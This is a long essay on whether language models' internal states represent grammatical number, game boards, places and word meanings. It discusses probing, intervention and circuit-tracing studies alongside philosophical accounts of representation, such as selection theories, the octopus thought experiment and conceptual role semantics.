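Setting α to 1 removes that part, and setting it to 2 produces its mirror image. Removal should leave BERT choosing the right verb about half the time, while a successful reversal should make it choose the wrong one. With α = 5 at the eighth of twelve layers, BERT went from choosing the right verb 91.7% of the time to choosing the wrong one 84.6% of the time. That setting moves the activity to the opposite side, four times as far out as it started. This is more than a swap of singular for plural, though smaller values gave a similar pattern.

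Hao and Linzen also checked for side effects. Making the same change to words other than nouns and verbs did not make those words harder to predict, whereas a change along eight random directions increased BERT's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the words, about 53-fold. But changing only the subject's activity had no effect when another word also showed the subject's number, as "admires" does in "The author that admires the teachers", because BERT could then rely on another copy of the information.

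Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) had already tried the repair in *Under the Hood*. They studied an older kind of network that reads one word at a time. Probes on the memory state of its second layer predicted the subject's grammatical number with 91% accuracy in sentences where the network preferred the correct verb, but only 65% where it preferred the wrong one. In the second group, the number was often already encoded wrongly when the network read the subject. The researchers therefore paused the network after the subject, used a probe to predict the number, and adjusted the activity to move the prediction slightly towards the right answer before letting the network read on.

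The network's accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense variants of them. There were only 41 ordinary sentences, so the network got three more verbs right on those, and 18 more on the 369 nonsense variants. Correcting the state sometimes corrected the verb, which is modest evidence of the kind the third condition requires.

### The frog, the fly and the bee

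In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the property before running the test. A feature that passes a test for the subject's number might also pass a test for another property that usually occurs with that number. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) similarly warns that probes for grammatical category may succeed by recognising particular words.

Philosophers call a version of this difficulty the disjunction problem, and the puzzle about the frog and the pellets is one case of it. If the frog also sometimes snaps at bees, the state in its visual system correlates better with the presence of a fly or a bee than with flies alone. But if the state tracks the presence of either insect, snapping at a bee is no mistake. One can explain away any error in the same way, by adding its cause to the list of things the state tracks.

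*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes Jerry Fodor's answer, which is that some causal connections depend on others. A painted mule can make someone think of a zebra, but only because zebras do. Similarly, one might say that bees trigger the frog's state only because flies do, and not the other way round.

A more popular answer appeals to natural selection. Frogs with this state ate more flies and left more descendants. Snapping at bees did not help them, so the state's function is to detect flies, not bees. It has this function even if it is wrong most of the time, as it might be in a meadow full of bees.

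But the state's history also fits other descriptions. Goldstein and Levinstein report Karen Neander's view that the corresponding state in toads represents small, dark, moving objects, since toads caught flies by responding to such objects. A bee is a small, dark, moving object, so on this view the state doesn't misrepresent bees. Others put more weight on what the animal does with the state, which favours the view that it represents flies or food. Both sides can agree on every fact about the animals' evolution, so selection narrows down what the state could represent but leaves more than one candidate.

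### How training could give a feature a function

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training selects features much as evolution selects traits. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a model early in training gives "are" a probability of 0.5 after "The keys to the cabinet". When the text continues with "are", the penalty is 0.69. If the model had carried forward the subject's grammatical number and given "are" 0.9, the penalty would have been about 0.11. The training program therefore strengthens weights that carry the subject's number forward. Over many sentences, these weights persist because the activity they produce varies with the subject's number, and the frog's state got its function from the same sort of fact. B would not get a function this way, because it does not affect the penalty.

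Mutations are random, while the training program adjusts weights to lower the penalty. Goldstein and Levinstein think this difference doesn't matter, which seems right because a trait's function depends on why it persisted, not how it first appeared. The philosopher Nicholas Shea likewise counts learning and natural selection among the processes that stabilise behaviour and so make representation possible.

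A feature can have a function other than predicting text even if training selects only for predicting text. Natural selection favours whatever leads to more descendants, but hearts still have the function of pumping blood. Inferring that a feature can have no other function resembles what Millière and Buckner call the "redescription fallacy", which treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does.

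A real feature has a messier history than the invented one. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) followed the mechanism for subject-verb agreement through the training of several Pythia models. At first the models always preferred singular verbs. Within 2% of the training steps, they had learned to make the verb agree with the subject, but the mechanism kept changing. In the larger model, two attention heads (parts of the attention step) controlled agreement early on, and a different head controlled it later. The set of neurons involved also shrank.

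Meanwhile, that model's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 94.8%, so better accuracy on these test sentences does not explain why the later head took over. The head might still have a function if training kept it in place because it carries the subject's number. To find out, researchers could disable the head partway through training and see whether further training restores it.

Harding mentions two more complications. Pretraining and post-training have different objectives, so a feature might acquire one function and then another. Models also learn some tasks from examples in a prompt, and it is unclear whether this kind of learning can give a state a function.

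### Cases on which the accounts disagree

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent something. The state carries information about the thing, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto carries information about both the streets and the ink at the print shop, but it represents only the streets because nothing its owner does with it concerns the ink.

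Unlike Harding, Yetman does not tie representation to a particular task, because a map helps with any journey across the city. The two accounts differ on a network retrained on text in which every verb has the wrong form. Suppose retraining leaves the number feature unchanged and reverses only its effect on the verb, so that the network writes "The keys is". Removing the feature would then improve the network's English, because without it the network would guess the verb form and get about half the verbs right. By Harding's test, the network therefore does not use the feature to write correct English, though it does use it to match the new text. Yetman can say that the feature represents number without specifying a task, because the network's behaviour still depends robustly on number.

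Harding's and Yetman's accounts differ from selection theories in how they treat a network whose random weights happen to make it an exact copy of a trained one. Harding's tests would give the same results for both networks, and Yetman's conditions would hold for both. On a selection theory, however, the copy's features represent nothing, because nothing selected them. Goldstein and Levinstein draw five conditions from different theories, without choosing between the theories, and argue that language models satisfy all five. The conditions are carrying information, causing behaviour, supporting familiar patterns of reasoning, mirroring the structure of what is represented, and arising through selection. The copy plausibly meets the first four but not the last.

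Yetman also rejects Harding's requirement that misrepresentation be possible. Someone who holds an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost, and someone who stays on the highways will do fine with a map that gets only the highways right. So success and failure don't always depend on how accurate the map is. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also drops the requirement as redundant, because its account of belief already requires accuracy.

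Yetman's examples are convincing about success and failure, but they don't show that something can represent without being able to misrepresent. The highway map misrepresents the side streets even if its owner never visits them. Harding also says only that errors typically affect performance, which allows for exceptions.

### Where the standard of correctness comes from

Giulianelli and colleagues supplied the correct grammatical number for each sentence, and their repair procedure moved the network's activity towards it. With the labels swapped, it would have moved the activity the other way. Hao and Linzen pushed activity towards the wrong number, and they too used the sentences' known numbers to count the resulting verbs as errors. Probes and interventions can show what a state varies with and what it causes, but not which of its values is correct for a given sentence.

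In Harding's framework, the researcher stipulates the task and what counts as doing it well. Harding says that the framework's three conditions do little to settle exactly what a state represents. Harding allows that if no intervention can separate two properties, there may be no fact about which one the state represents.

The function a feature was selected for could supply a standard that does not depend on the researcher's labels. Price could accept such a standard because something can have one without making claims, as a fuel gauge does.

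But the training penalty depends on how well a model predicts what people wrote, and people sometimes write "The key to the cabinets are". Yao and colleagues note that the mistakes remaining in the larger model at the end of training occurred in sentences with a distracting noun of the opposite number from the subject. When the feature leads to "are" in such a sentence, it is wrong if its function is to vary with the number of the subject, but right if its function is to vary with the verb the writer will use and the writer makes the same slip. The two properties coincide in nearly all written English, so relying on either would have lowered the penalty, and a researcher who labels the feature "subject number" is assuming the first function rather than the second.

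## Whether a model trained on text tracks the world or only the text

Grammatical number is a property of sentences, so a network trained only on text can track it. It is harder to see how such a network could track anything that sentences are about. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a thought experiment to argue that a system with access only to text cannot learn what words mean, and much of the later debate responds to that thought experiment.

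### The octopus on the telegraph line

Bender and Koller argue that a language model trained on text does not know what its words mean, and they illustrate this with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, stranded on neighbouring islands, send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, which knows no English and has never seen the islands, taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders, sending whatever the other would probably have sent. In their view, the octopus does not know what its messages mean, because it cannot connect the signal "coconut" with coconuts.

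Bender and Koller also expected the octopus to be found out, for example when an islander asks how to build a coconut catapult. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that language models often answer such questions plausibly, and restates the argument so that the islanders might never notice the switch. In this version, even perfect replies would have no meaning except what readers give them, so the argument no longer predicts that the octopus will fail.

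Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies the argument to internal states. The question is whether any state inside the model is about coconuts, or all of them are about the word "coconut" and its neighbouring words.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that indirect contact is often enough. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have heard of it from others. Similarly, people who deal with coconuts write about them, which gives a model trained on that writing indirect contact with coconuts. But Williams points out that people often mention coconuts that are absent, are imaginary or no longer exist, so a state in the model that varies with the word "coconut" varies only loosely with the presence of coconuts. This is a serious problem for the idea that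 the state signals a nearby coconut, as a fuel gauge signals fuel. It is less serious for lasting facts, such as which city is the capital of Poland, because thousands of independent texts agree on them.

### Why a match is not enough

Lasting facts often form a pattern, such as the distances between cities or the similarities between colours. A network might represent such a pattern by having internal states that map onto the cities or colours and are related to one another in the same way. Philosophers call this a structural correspondence.

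The standard example is the "place cells" in the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a particular location, and cells for adjacent locations tend to be active together. The pattern of shared activity therefore mirrors the layout of the rat's surroundings, although nothing in the brain needs to be arranged like a map. According to several models of route planning, the brain can find the shortest route to a goal by running this network of cells while the rat stands still.

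Someone who can freely choose the mapping and the relations will find a structural correspondence between almost any two collections of the same size. For example, Oslo is further north than Rome, and Rome is further north than Cairo. If we have three mugs of different weights and assign the heaviest to Oslo, the next to Rome and the lightest to Cairo, then "heavier than" among the mugs matches "further north than" among the cities, but the mugs do not represent the cities.

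Williams therefore asks two further questions. First, does later processing respond to the internal relations? Neurons differ slightly in colour, and their shades might happen to match something in a person's surroundings, but no process in the brain responds to the shades. Second, does the system's success depend on how well the internal structure matches the outside one? Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but that match would not help explain how the frog catches flies, even if its brain uses those distances.

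Text creates a special version of this problem. If a model's states for colour words mirror how people use those words, and that use mirrors the colours, then the model's states will mirror the colours too. But the match with word use may explain everything the model does, in which case the match with the colours is a by-product.

### A board game learned from lists of moves

An early test used the board game Othello as a small world that researchers could know completely. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc between two of the player's own, and trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the current position, which a list of past moves does not show directly.

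Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The model received each move as one of 60 tokens, with no indication that the tokens stood for squares on a grid. In new games, its preferred next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memory could not explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed one of the four possible opening moves, and with it a quarter of all possible games, from the training data.

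The researchers then trained probes to read the board position from the network's activity. Simple linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong. More complicated probes got 1.7% wrong after the seventh of eight layers, compared with about 26% when applied to an untrained network. To test whether the network used this information, the researchers changed its activity until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour, and repeated the change at each later layer. The network's predictions shifted towards moves that would be legal on the altered board.

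A year later, Nanda and colleagues showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) why the simple probes had failed. The network records squares as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player whose turn it is, rather than as black or white. The direction for "mine" corresponds to black on one turn and white on the next, so a linear probe for black finds no consistent direction. Probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" worked well, and flipping a square along these directions changed the predicted moves accordingly.

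Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and report, in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without supervision. The features were very similar across models. But Millière and Buckner describe research from 2024 suggesting that Othello-GPT has no single procedure for working out the position. It seems to combine many local rules (a "bag of heuristics") that sometimes conflict but usually give the right answer together.

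Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what networks like this rely on when they learn something new. They gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1, retrained the network on a small sample, and looked at the labels it gave to other games. They repeated this with new random labels. If a network relies on the board, two lists of moves that lead to the same position should always get the same label, while two that lead to different positions should match only about half the time, by chance. But the networks tended to group positions by which next moves they allowed, even when the boards differed.

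The same researchers trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted orbits accurately even in new solar systems. They then retrained it on a few examples of the gravitational force on a planet. The forces it then predicted did not fit any sensible law, and the best-fitting law changed from one sample to another. The network could predict a planet's next position, as Kepler could, but it had not learned anything like Newton's explanation of orbits.

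These results may be compatible with the earlier interventions. Othello-GPT could work out the position in its middle layers and then, near the end, keep mainly the list of legal moves. That would fit Li and colleagues' finding that their probe got 1.7% of squares wrong after the seventh layer and 4.6% after the eighth. The board representation would then be a real step in the computation, but retraining would not easily put it to other uses.

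Whether Othello-GPT has a "world model" depends on how the term is defined. Millière and Buckner give a minimal definition: a representation that preserves the structure of the system's environment and that the system's success depends on. Othello-GPT appears to meet this definition, but it probably fails a stricter one that requires a single coherent account of the whole domain. Many cognitive scientists would also require that the system try out future moves internally before choosing one, and there is no evidence that Othello-GPT does this.

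Othello has a further limitation as a test of the octopus argument. A short program can compute the position from the list of moves alone, and the 20 million random games were never played on any board. So we can equally well say that the network tracks the board or that it tracks a complicated property of the list. The experiment shows that predicting text can produce more than a record of which words follow which. To find out whether a network can track something outside its text, researchers need a case in which the text and the facts can differ.

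### Colours, places and capitals

Ordinary language provides such cases, because people can be wrong about the world. Williams reviews several studies of models trained on it. In 2021 Abdou and colleagues measured the activity that colour words produce in BERT and two similar models, and compared it with a three-dimensional space in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activity. The match was modest but statistically significant. One would also expect it if the models had learned only how people use colour words.

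Gurnee and Tegmark found a comparable match for time and space in 2023. Linear probes could estimate the dates of events and the locations of landmarks from activity in the Llama-2 and Pythia models. For example, the activity for different events was ordered by date along one direction. This doesn't show that the models use the ordering.

In the same year, Chen and colleagues tested more directly whether models use this kind of information. They trained probes to read a city's latitude and longitude from the internal activity of two other models, then pushed that activity towards or away from the values the probe associated with the city's real location. The models had to complete sentences saying which country the city is in. Pushing the activity away from the right location made the answers much worse, but pushing it towards that location helped only slightly, perhaps because the models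 were already doing about as well as they could.

In 2024 Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick studied how models name capital cities. When a model was given France and Paris as an example and then asked about Poland, its answer partway through processing was "Poland". Certain layers then added a vector to the model's activity, which changed the answer to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, "China" became "Beijing" and "Somalia" became "Mogadishu". Often the answer did not change, but the right city moved up the model's ranking of possible next words. In 37% of cases the vector had no effect. The method failed less often for other relations, such as the one between a verb and its past tense.

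This is the best evidence in Williams's review that models are sensitive to relations between internal states. Williams speculates about how the mechanism might work. Suppose the vector for "France" is [1, 2] and the vector for "Paris" is [4, 3], so the step from the first to the second is [3, 1]. If the vector for "Poland" is [2, 5], the same step leads to [5, 6], and the model produces "Warsaw" if that is where the word's vector lies. The step would then correspond to the relation between a country and its capital, but equally well to a regularity in text, where "Poland" and "Warsaw" occur together in much the same way as "France" and "Paris".

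### If Poland moved its capital

Suppose that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but the news has not yet spread, so most people still complete "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw". A model that has not been retrained does the same. Its answer is false but matches what most people write, so whether it has made a mistake depends on whether its task is to answer truly or to predict text.

Williams uses this example to show that we must know what counts as success before we can say whether success depends on a match with the world. He looks to the model's history for the answer, much as selection theories do for frogs, and defines success by the feedback that reinforced the behaviour during training. For a model that has only been pretrained, success is predicting the next token.

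Pretraining would strongly favour the outdated answer. In an invented example, training continues after the move on texts of which 90% still say "Warsaw" and 10% say "Kraków". A model that gives those two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an average penalty of about 0.33. A model that reverses the probabilities, and so usually gives the true answer, has an average penalty of about 2.08. Training would turn the second model into something like the first.

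A pretrained model may still have a state for the actual capital. Texts come from many kinds of writers, and it might be efficient for the model to work out the true answer first and then adjust it, for example when the text imitates someone bad at geography. The state used in the first step could then have the function of tracking capitals, and the output "Warsaw" would be a success even though the state that led to it was in error.

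Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model tracks the world or only the text. Some countries are mentioned more often with a large city than with their capital, as may be true of Australia and Sydney, or Nigeria and Lagos. Researchers could adjust a model's activity to match the true capitals more closely, and separately adjust it to match the most common word pairs more closely. If the model relies on the true capitals, the first adjustment should improve its performance more. For a pretrained model, performance has to mean how well it predicts text.

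The study by Chen and colleagues falls short of this in two ways. They scored answers by whether they were true, although neither model had been trained on human feedback, and they did not compare the effects of real locations with those of patterns in the text. They showed that disturbing the location information makes the answers worse, but the same might happen in a model that relied only on which place names occur together.

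### Does feedback select for truth?

Most people now use models that have also been through post-training, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think this makes the crucial difference. The published version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for an internal state to refer to something in the world. The state must stand in the right causal and informational relations to the thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Text provides the relations, though only indirectly. Their main argument is that human feedback provides the function.

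In one thought experiment, judges compare pairs of answers and choose the one that contains more truth and fewer falsehoods. Training then makes the chosen answers more probable and the rejected ones less probable. Internal states persist if they help the model give accurate answers, and accuracy depends on how the world is, so these states acquire the function of tracking the world. They would have this function even if the model still made many mistakes.

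Grindrod objected in 2024 that feedback adds only marginally to what models can do, so it would be odd if feedback determined whether they represent the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that whether a system's states have content doesn't depend on how impressive the system is. Simple organisms have states that represent things, while a very capable system might have none. This seems right, but they still have to show that feedback acted on the particular state. If pretraining produced a feature for capitals and feedback affected only the model's tone, the feature did not get its function from feedback. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a similar limit, saying that the argument applies in domains where the judges emphasised accuracy.

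A greater difficulty is that judges can reward only what they take to be true. If they have not heard about Kraków, they will prefer the answer "Warsaw", and training will favour whatever produces it. Feedback might therefore select for states that track the judges' opinions, much as pretraining might select for states that track what people write. Truth and opinion usually agree, so either could explain why a state persisted, just as both "fly" and "small, dark, moving object" fit the frog's history.

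Coelho Mollo and Millière regard traditional worries about exactly what a state represents as misguided, because they see theories of representation as explanatory tools. But here the two descriptions make different predictions, which researchers could test by finding facts that judges often get wrong and checking whether the model's states follow the facts or the judges' opinions. The argument is stronger where judges look answers up, since the facts then help determine which answers they reward. It is stronger still where a program checks the answer by running the model's code, because the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of that particular answer.

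Their second, more tentative argument concerns pretraining alone. There are far more ways of describing the world than facts to describe. Suppose there are 200 countries and 1,000 ways of asking for a capital. A model could memorise 200,000 answers, or it could learn 200 capitals and 1,000 forms of question, which takes much less storage. Training therefore favours states that stand for whatever the many sentences depend on. They offer Othello-GPT as an example and expect the argument to work only in limited domains. Sentences about Poland's capital depend partly on where the government is and partly on what writers believe about its location, and the model saves the same amount of storage whichever of these it learns.

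On this view, as on other selection theories, two identical models can represent different things if their histories differ. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model that goes through pretraining only but happens to end up with the same weights as a model that also received feedback. If a state in the second model gets its content from feedback, the matching state in the first model lacks that content. Researchers would therefore need to know how a model was trained to find out what its features represent.

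Training a model on images as well as text does not guarantee that it tracks the world. A model that learns to pair images with captions may connect words to patterns of pixels without having any state whose function is to track dogs. A language model that passes commands to a separately controlled robot may also lack such states. In a blog post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast these cases with newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which is trained on a combination of images, language and records of movement. At least some of its internal states persist because they help the robot act successfully on the objects around it. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that the states of language models may track features of the world that do not match human concepts, in which case a researcher's label "capital city" could be only roughly right.

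Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that the connection between a representation and its referent is what matters, but holds that the problem remains unsolved. Someone might also repeat Putnam's complaint that a causal and historical account of the connection is just more words. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that the causal history itself is supposed to connect a state to the world, whether or not their description of it does.

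In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant draws a different conclusion from similar facts about training. Ruyant treats a language model as something like a map or a scientific model, and holds that norms of appropriate use determine what such things represent. A map of Lisbon still represents Lisbon when a confused tourist uses it in Brussels. The makers of a language model choose and filter its texts and use feedback to shape its answers, so on this view the model represents a class of appropriate texts rather than the world directly. This claim is about what the whole model represents to its users, so it could be true even if some state inside the model has the function of tracking capitals.

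### A limit on what words alone convey

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, prove a result that seems to support the octopus argument. It concerns how well any system can recover what a speaker meant from the speaker's words alone. The uncertainty that the words leave has two parts:

uncertainty given the words = uncertainty that remains even in context + uncertainty that only context can remove

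The first part is usually small, because people mostly understand each other, but the second can be large. For example, a Mandarin speaker can leave out the pronoun in "Do you have chewing gum?" A listener at the same dinner table will know who is meant, but someone who sees only the words may not.

This uncertainty sets a minimum on how often a system must guess wrong. If *e* is the proportion of wrong guesses, then:

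uncertainty given the words ≤ H₂(*e*) + *e* × log₂(number of possible meanings − 1)

H₂(*e*) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether a given guess is wrong. Suppose there are 12 possible pronouns, speakers leave the pronoun out of one sentence in five, and each omission leaves 2 bits of uncertainty. The average uncertainty over all sentences is 0.4 bits. If 4% of guesses are wrong, the right-hand side is 0.38 bits, less than the 0.4 required. It reaches 0.4 bits at about 4.2%, so no system can be right more than about 95.8% of the time. This limit comes from the language, so more training data or a better network cannot raise it.

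Cheng and Cotterell tested the result on about 905,000 short lines from Chinese television subtitles, a fifth of which left out the pronoun. They estimated that no system could identify more than about 93% of the pronouns. A simple rule that reads off the pronoun if there is one and otherwise guesses "I" was right 85% of the time. Probes on six models, with up to 14 billion parameters, did not do much better. Three of these models had also been trained on images, but this did not help because the probes still had only the activity produced by a single line of text.

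The theorem is sound, but it supports the octopus argument less than the paper's title suggests. Cheng and Cotterell count everything except the current utterance as context, including the earlier conversation, so a language model that reads a whole conversation has much of the context. The limit also applies to a human who reads only one line of subtitles. The theorem does not limit what a model can learn from a large collection of texts about lasting facts, such as which city is Poland's capital. It does apply if an islander telegraphs "Bring me that one", because neither the octopus nor the islander at the other end can tell from the words alone which coconut is meant.

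Their second experiment, which bears on the earlier work on colour, used a game in which a speaker described one of three colour chips so that a listener who saw the same three could pick it out. Cheng and Cotterell used almost 39,000 rounds in which the listener chose correctly. They calculated that no system could use the words alone to estimate the shade to within a set distance more than 70% of the time, and all six models did worse than that. A listener who hears "darkish red" can choose correctly because only one of the three chips fits the description. A model may have learned from text that dark red is closer to brown than to turquoise, as the 2021 study suggests, but it still cannot determine from the words which dark red the speaker was looking at.

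## Inferential role inside a network

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply to Bender and Koller that the octopus's word "coconut" is not meaningless, even if the octopus has never had contact with coconuts. They use the example of a postage stamp. We can imagine stamps made of clear glass, stamps larger than a house for very large parcels, and stamps that exist only online. Nobody who knows the word has considered everything it could apply to, so they conclude that what it refers to cannot fix its meaning. Very roughly, all the imagined stamps are things people pay for and attach to letters to get the letters delivered. On this view, "stamp" gets its meaning from its connections to "pay", "letter" and "deliver".

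### Conceptual role semantics and its difficulties

This view is called conceptual role semantics. Piantadosi and Hill illustrate it with the equation force = mass × acceleration, an example from Ned Block, one of the view's main defenders. The equation doesn't quite define any of the three terms, but it connects them. Someone who knows that a 2-kilogram trolley is accelerating at 3 metres per second squared can infer that the force on it is 6 newtons, even with only a vague idea of what forces ultimately are.

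Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, which, like colour, matters for some words and not for others. The octopus therefore lacks part of the role of "coconut", such as what coconuts look like, but may have much of the rest. They add that meaning depends on how a model's internal states relate to each other, so nobody can determine it from the model's training data or objective.

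Much of their evidence concerns similarity. Models place words close together when people judge them similar, and the match has improved as models have got better. But *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that conceptual role semantics traditionally also requires sensitivity to inferences and to how concepts combine. Similarity is a poor substitute for sensitivity to inferences. A model may well place "hot" and "cold" close together because they occur in much the same sentences, yet "the soup is hot" rules out "the soup is cold".

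Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, thinks it would be odd to deny that models have this kind of meaning, since they do well on tests of inference and generalise to unseen text. Søgaard suspects that many who say models have only syntax would grant them this kind of meaning if pressed, and would deny only that the models' words refer to anything.

The theory itself has well-known difficulties. If every connection contributes to a word's meaning, people who disagree about stamps mean different things by "stamp", and may not be disagreeing. If only some connections contribute, the theory's defenders must say which ones. They can answer that meanings need only be similar, but then they must say which of one person's concepts to compare with which of another's, and that looks like the question the theory was meant to answer.

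Another difficulty is that a pattern of connections may fit several interpretations. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, illustrate this with an AND-gate, a circuit whose output voltage is high only when both its inputs are high. A conceptual role theorist may hold that "and" means what it does because people infer "A and B" from A together with B, and infer each of A and B from "A and B". The gate has the same structure, but it may just be part of an electrical panel. Even if we take it to be doing logic, the wiring doesn't settle which logical word it stands for:

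| First input | Second input | Output | If high means true | If low means true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | high | true and true: true | false or false: false |
| high | low | low | true and false: false | false or true: true |
| low | high | low | false and true: false | true or false: true |
| low | low | low | false and false: false | true or true: true |

The ambiguity disappears once we know which voltage counts as accepting a sentence, because accepting "A or B" doesn't justify accepting A. But we can't work out from the wiring which voltage that is.

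Connections to the world might help, and *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even a theory that starts from inference needs some, such as the link between seeing a cat and saying "this is a cat". Piantadosi and Hill can include such links in a word's role, but the role then consists partly of tracking, and the theory now depends on a relation to the environment.

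### From Dallas to Austin

To find out what roles a network's internal states have, researchers must look at how those states affect each other. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward steps that has 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. They labelled features by reading the texts that activate them. They could then trace which features increase or reduce the activity of others for a given prompt.

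One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It could have memorised this sentence, or something close to it. The tracing suggested that it reaches the answer by way of Texas:

1. "Dallas" activates features for Dallas, which activate features for Texas.
2. "Capital" activates features for capitals, which activate features that make the model more likely to name a capital.
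3. These and the Texas features together activate features that make the model say "Austin".

A shortcut that skips Texas operates alongside this route.

The substitute only approximates the real model, so the researchers tested the route by intervening on the model itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the capital features, the features for naming a capital became less active and the Texas features hardly changed. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model continued with something that wasn't a capital.

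They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found California features where the Texas features had been. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Replacing Texas with somewhere that isn't a US state sometimes required a stronger intervention, perhaps because such places fit less naturally into this route.

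This experiment gives a good example of a causal role. From "Dallas is in Texas" and "Austin is the capital of Texas", it follows that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas. Changing the middle term changed the model's answer in the same way it changes the argument's conclusion. A correct answer alone would have been much weaker evidence. However, the experiment covers only a small part of what people can infer about Texas, and it doesn't rule out that the features also have a tracking function.

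A feature's role can also depend on what else is active. The model completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. Its features for 4 + 5 make the output "9" more likely, but they also supply 9 to the next step when other features indicate that there is more to calculate. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that the published cases are successes. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why information moves between particular positions.

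### Opposites in three languages

The same researchers prompted the model in English, French and Chinese for the opposite of "small". In each language, features for opposites acted on features for smallness to produce features for largeness, while separate features tracked the language and selected the word.

The researchers could change these parts one at a time. They replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, which they had found using an English prompt. In all three languages, the model then answered with a synonym of "small". In English this was "little", according to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary of the study. The replacement features had to be about four times as active as normal to have this effect. Replacing the features for smallness with features for heat made the model give the opposite of "hot", again in the language of the prompt.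 Swapping the language features changed only the language of the answer.

Of the 27 features in the groups that the languages share, 20 were active on all three prompts, though only 10 mattered enough to appear in all three simplified diagrams. The researchers also compared translated paragraphs on many topics, dividing the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. Features were most often shared in the middle layers and least often at the beginning and end, where the model processes particular words.

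On Price's account, "London" and "Londres" co-refer because they have the same use-rule, which raises the question of whether sameness of use can be found inside a network. A shared feature is evidence that two words have part of their causal role in common, but it doesn't show that they have the same use-rule. For example, "petit" and "small" could share a feature for size, even though a French speaker's "petit ami" is a boyfriend and an English speaker's "small friend" is just a friend who is small.

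Words can also have the same use without sharing every causal link. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the shared features for largeness often have stronger direct effects on English words than on French or Chinese ones, so the model produces "large" and its translations in somewhat different ways. It would be strange to conclude that the French word means something else. Anyone who wants to infer sameness of use from a network must decide which links count, the same difficulty that arose with stamps. A representationalist will say that the features are shared because the words all track the same property, and the experiment doesn't rule this out.

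### What activates a feature and what it causes

Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) compares such labels with labels based on a feature's effects. One feature in the paper is active mainly on sentences about business and competition, but amplifying it makes the model more likely to write about war. Someone who knew only one of these facts would call it a business feature or a war feature, but together they suggest that it helps the model produce phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

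In the test of a feature's inputs, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passed if the first group activated it more. In the test of the feature's effects, that feature and two random ones were amplified separately, and a language model tried to pick out the resulting text that matched the label. On the first test, labels based on activating texts usually did better than labels based on effects. On the second they usually did worse, and the gap was sometimes 15 to 30 percentage points. Labels that combined both kinds of information did best overall.

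The researchers also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features. The labels were similar for 41. For 23, they described different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23, the label based on effects was a more general version of the other. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. All of these labels had passed both tests, so bad labelling alone doesn't explain the differences.

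Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found a similar split when they scored features in two of Google's Gemma models. A feature gets a high input score if the words that most activate it are also the words its vector most directly promotes. It gets a high output score if amplifying it makes the model much more likely to produce the promoted words. Few features scored high on both. High input scores were typical in the first half of the layers, and high output scores were typical in the last third. Features in between tended to score low on both.

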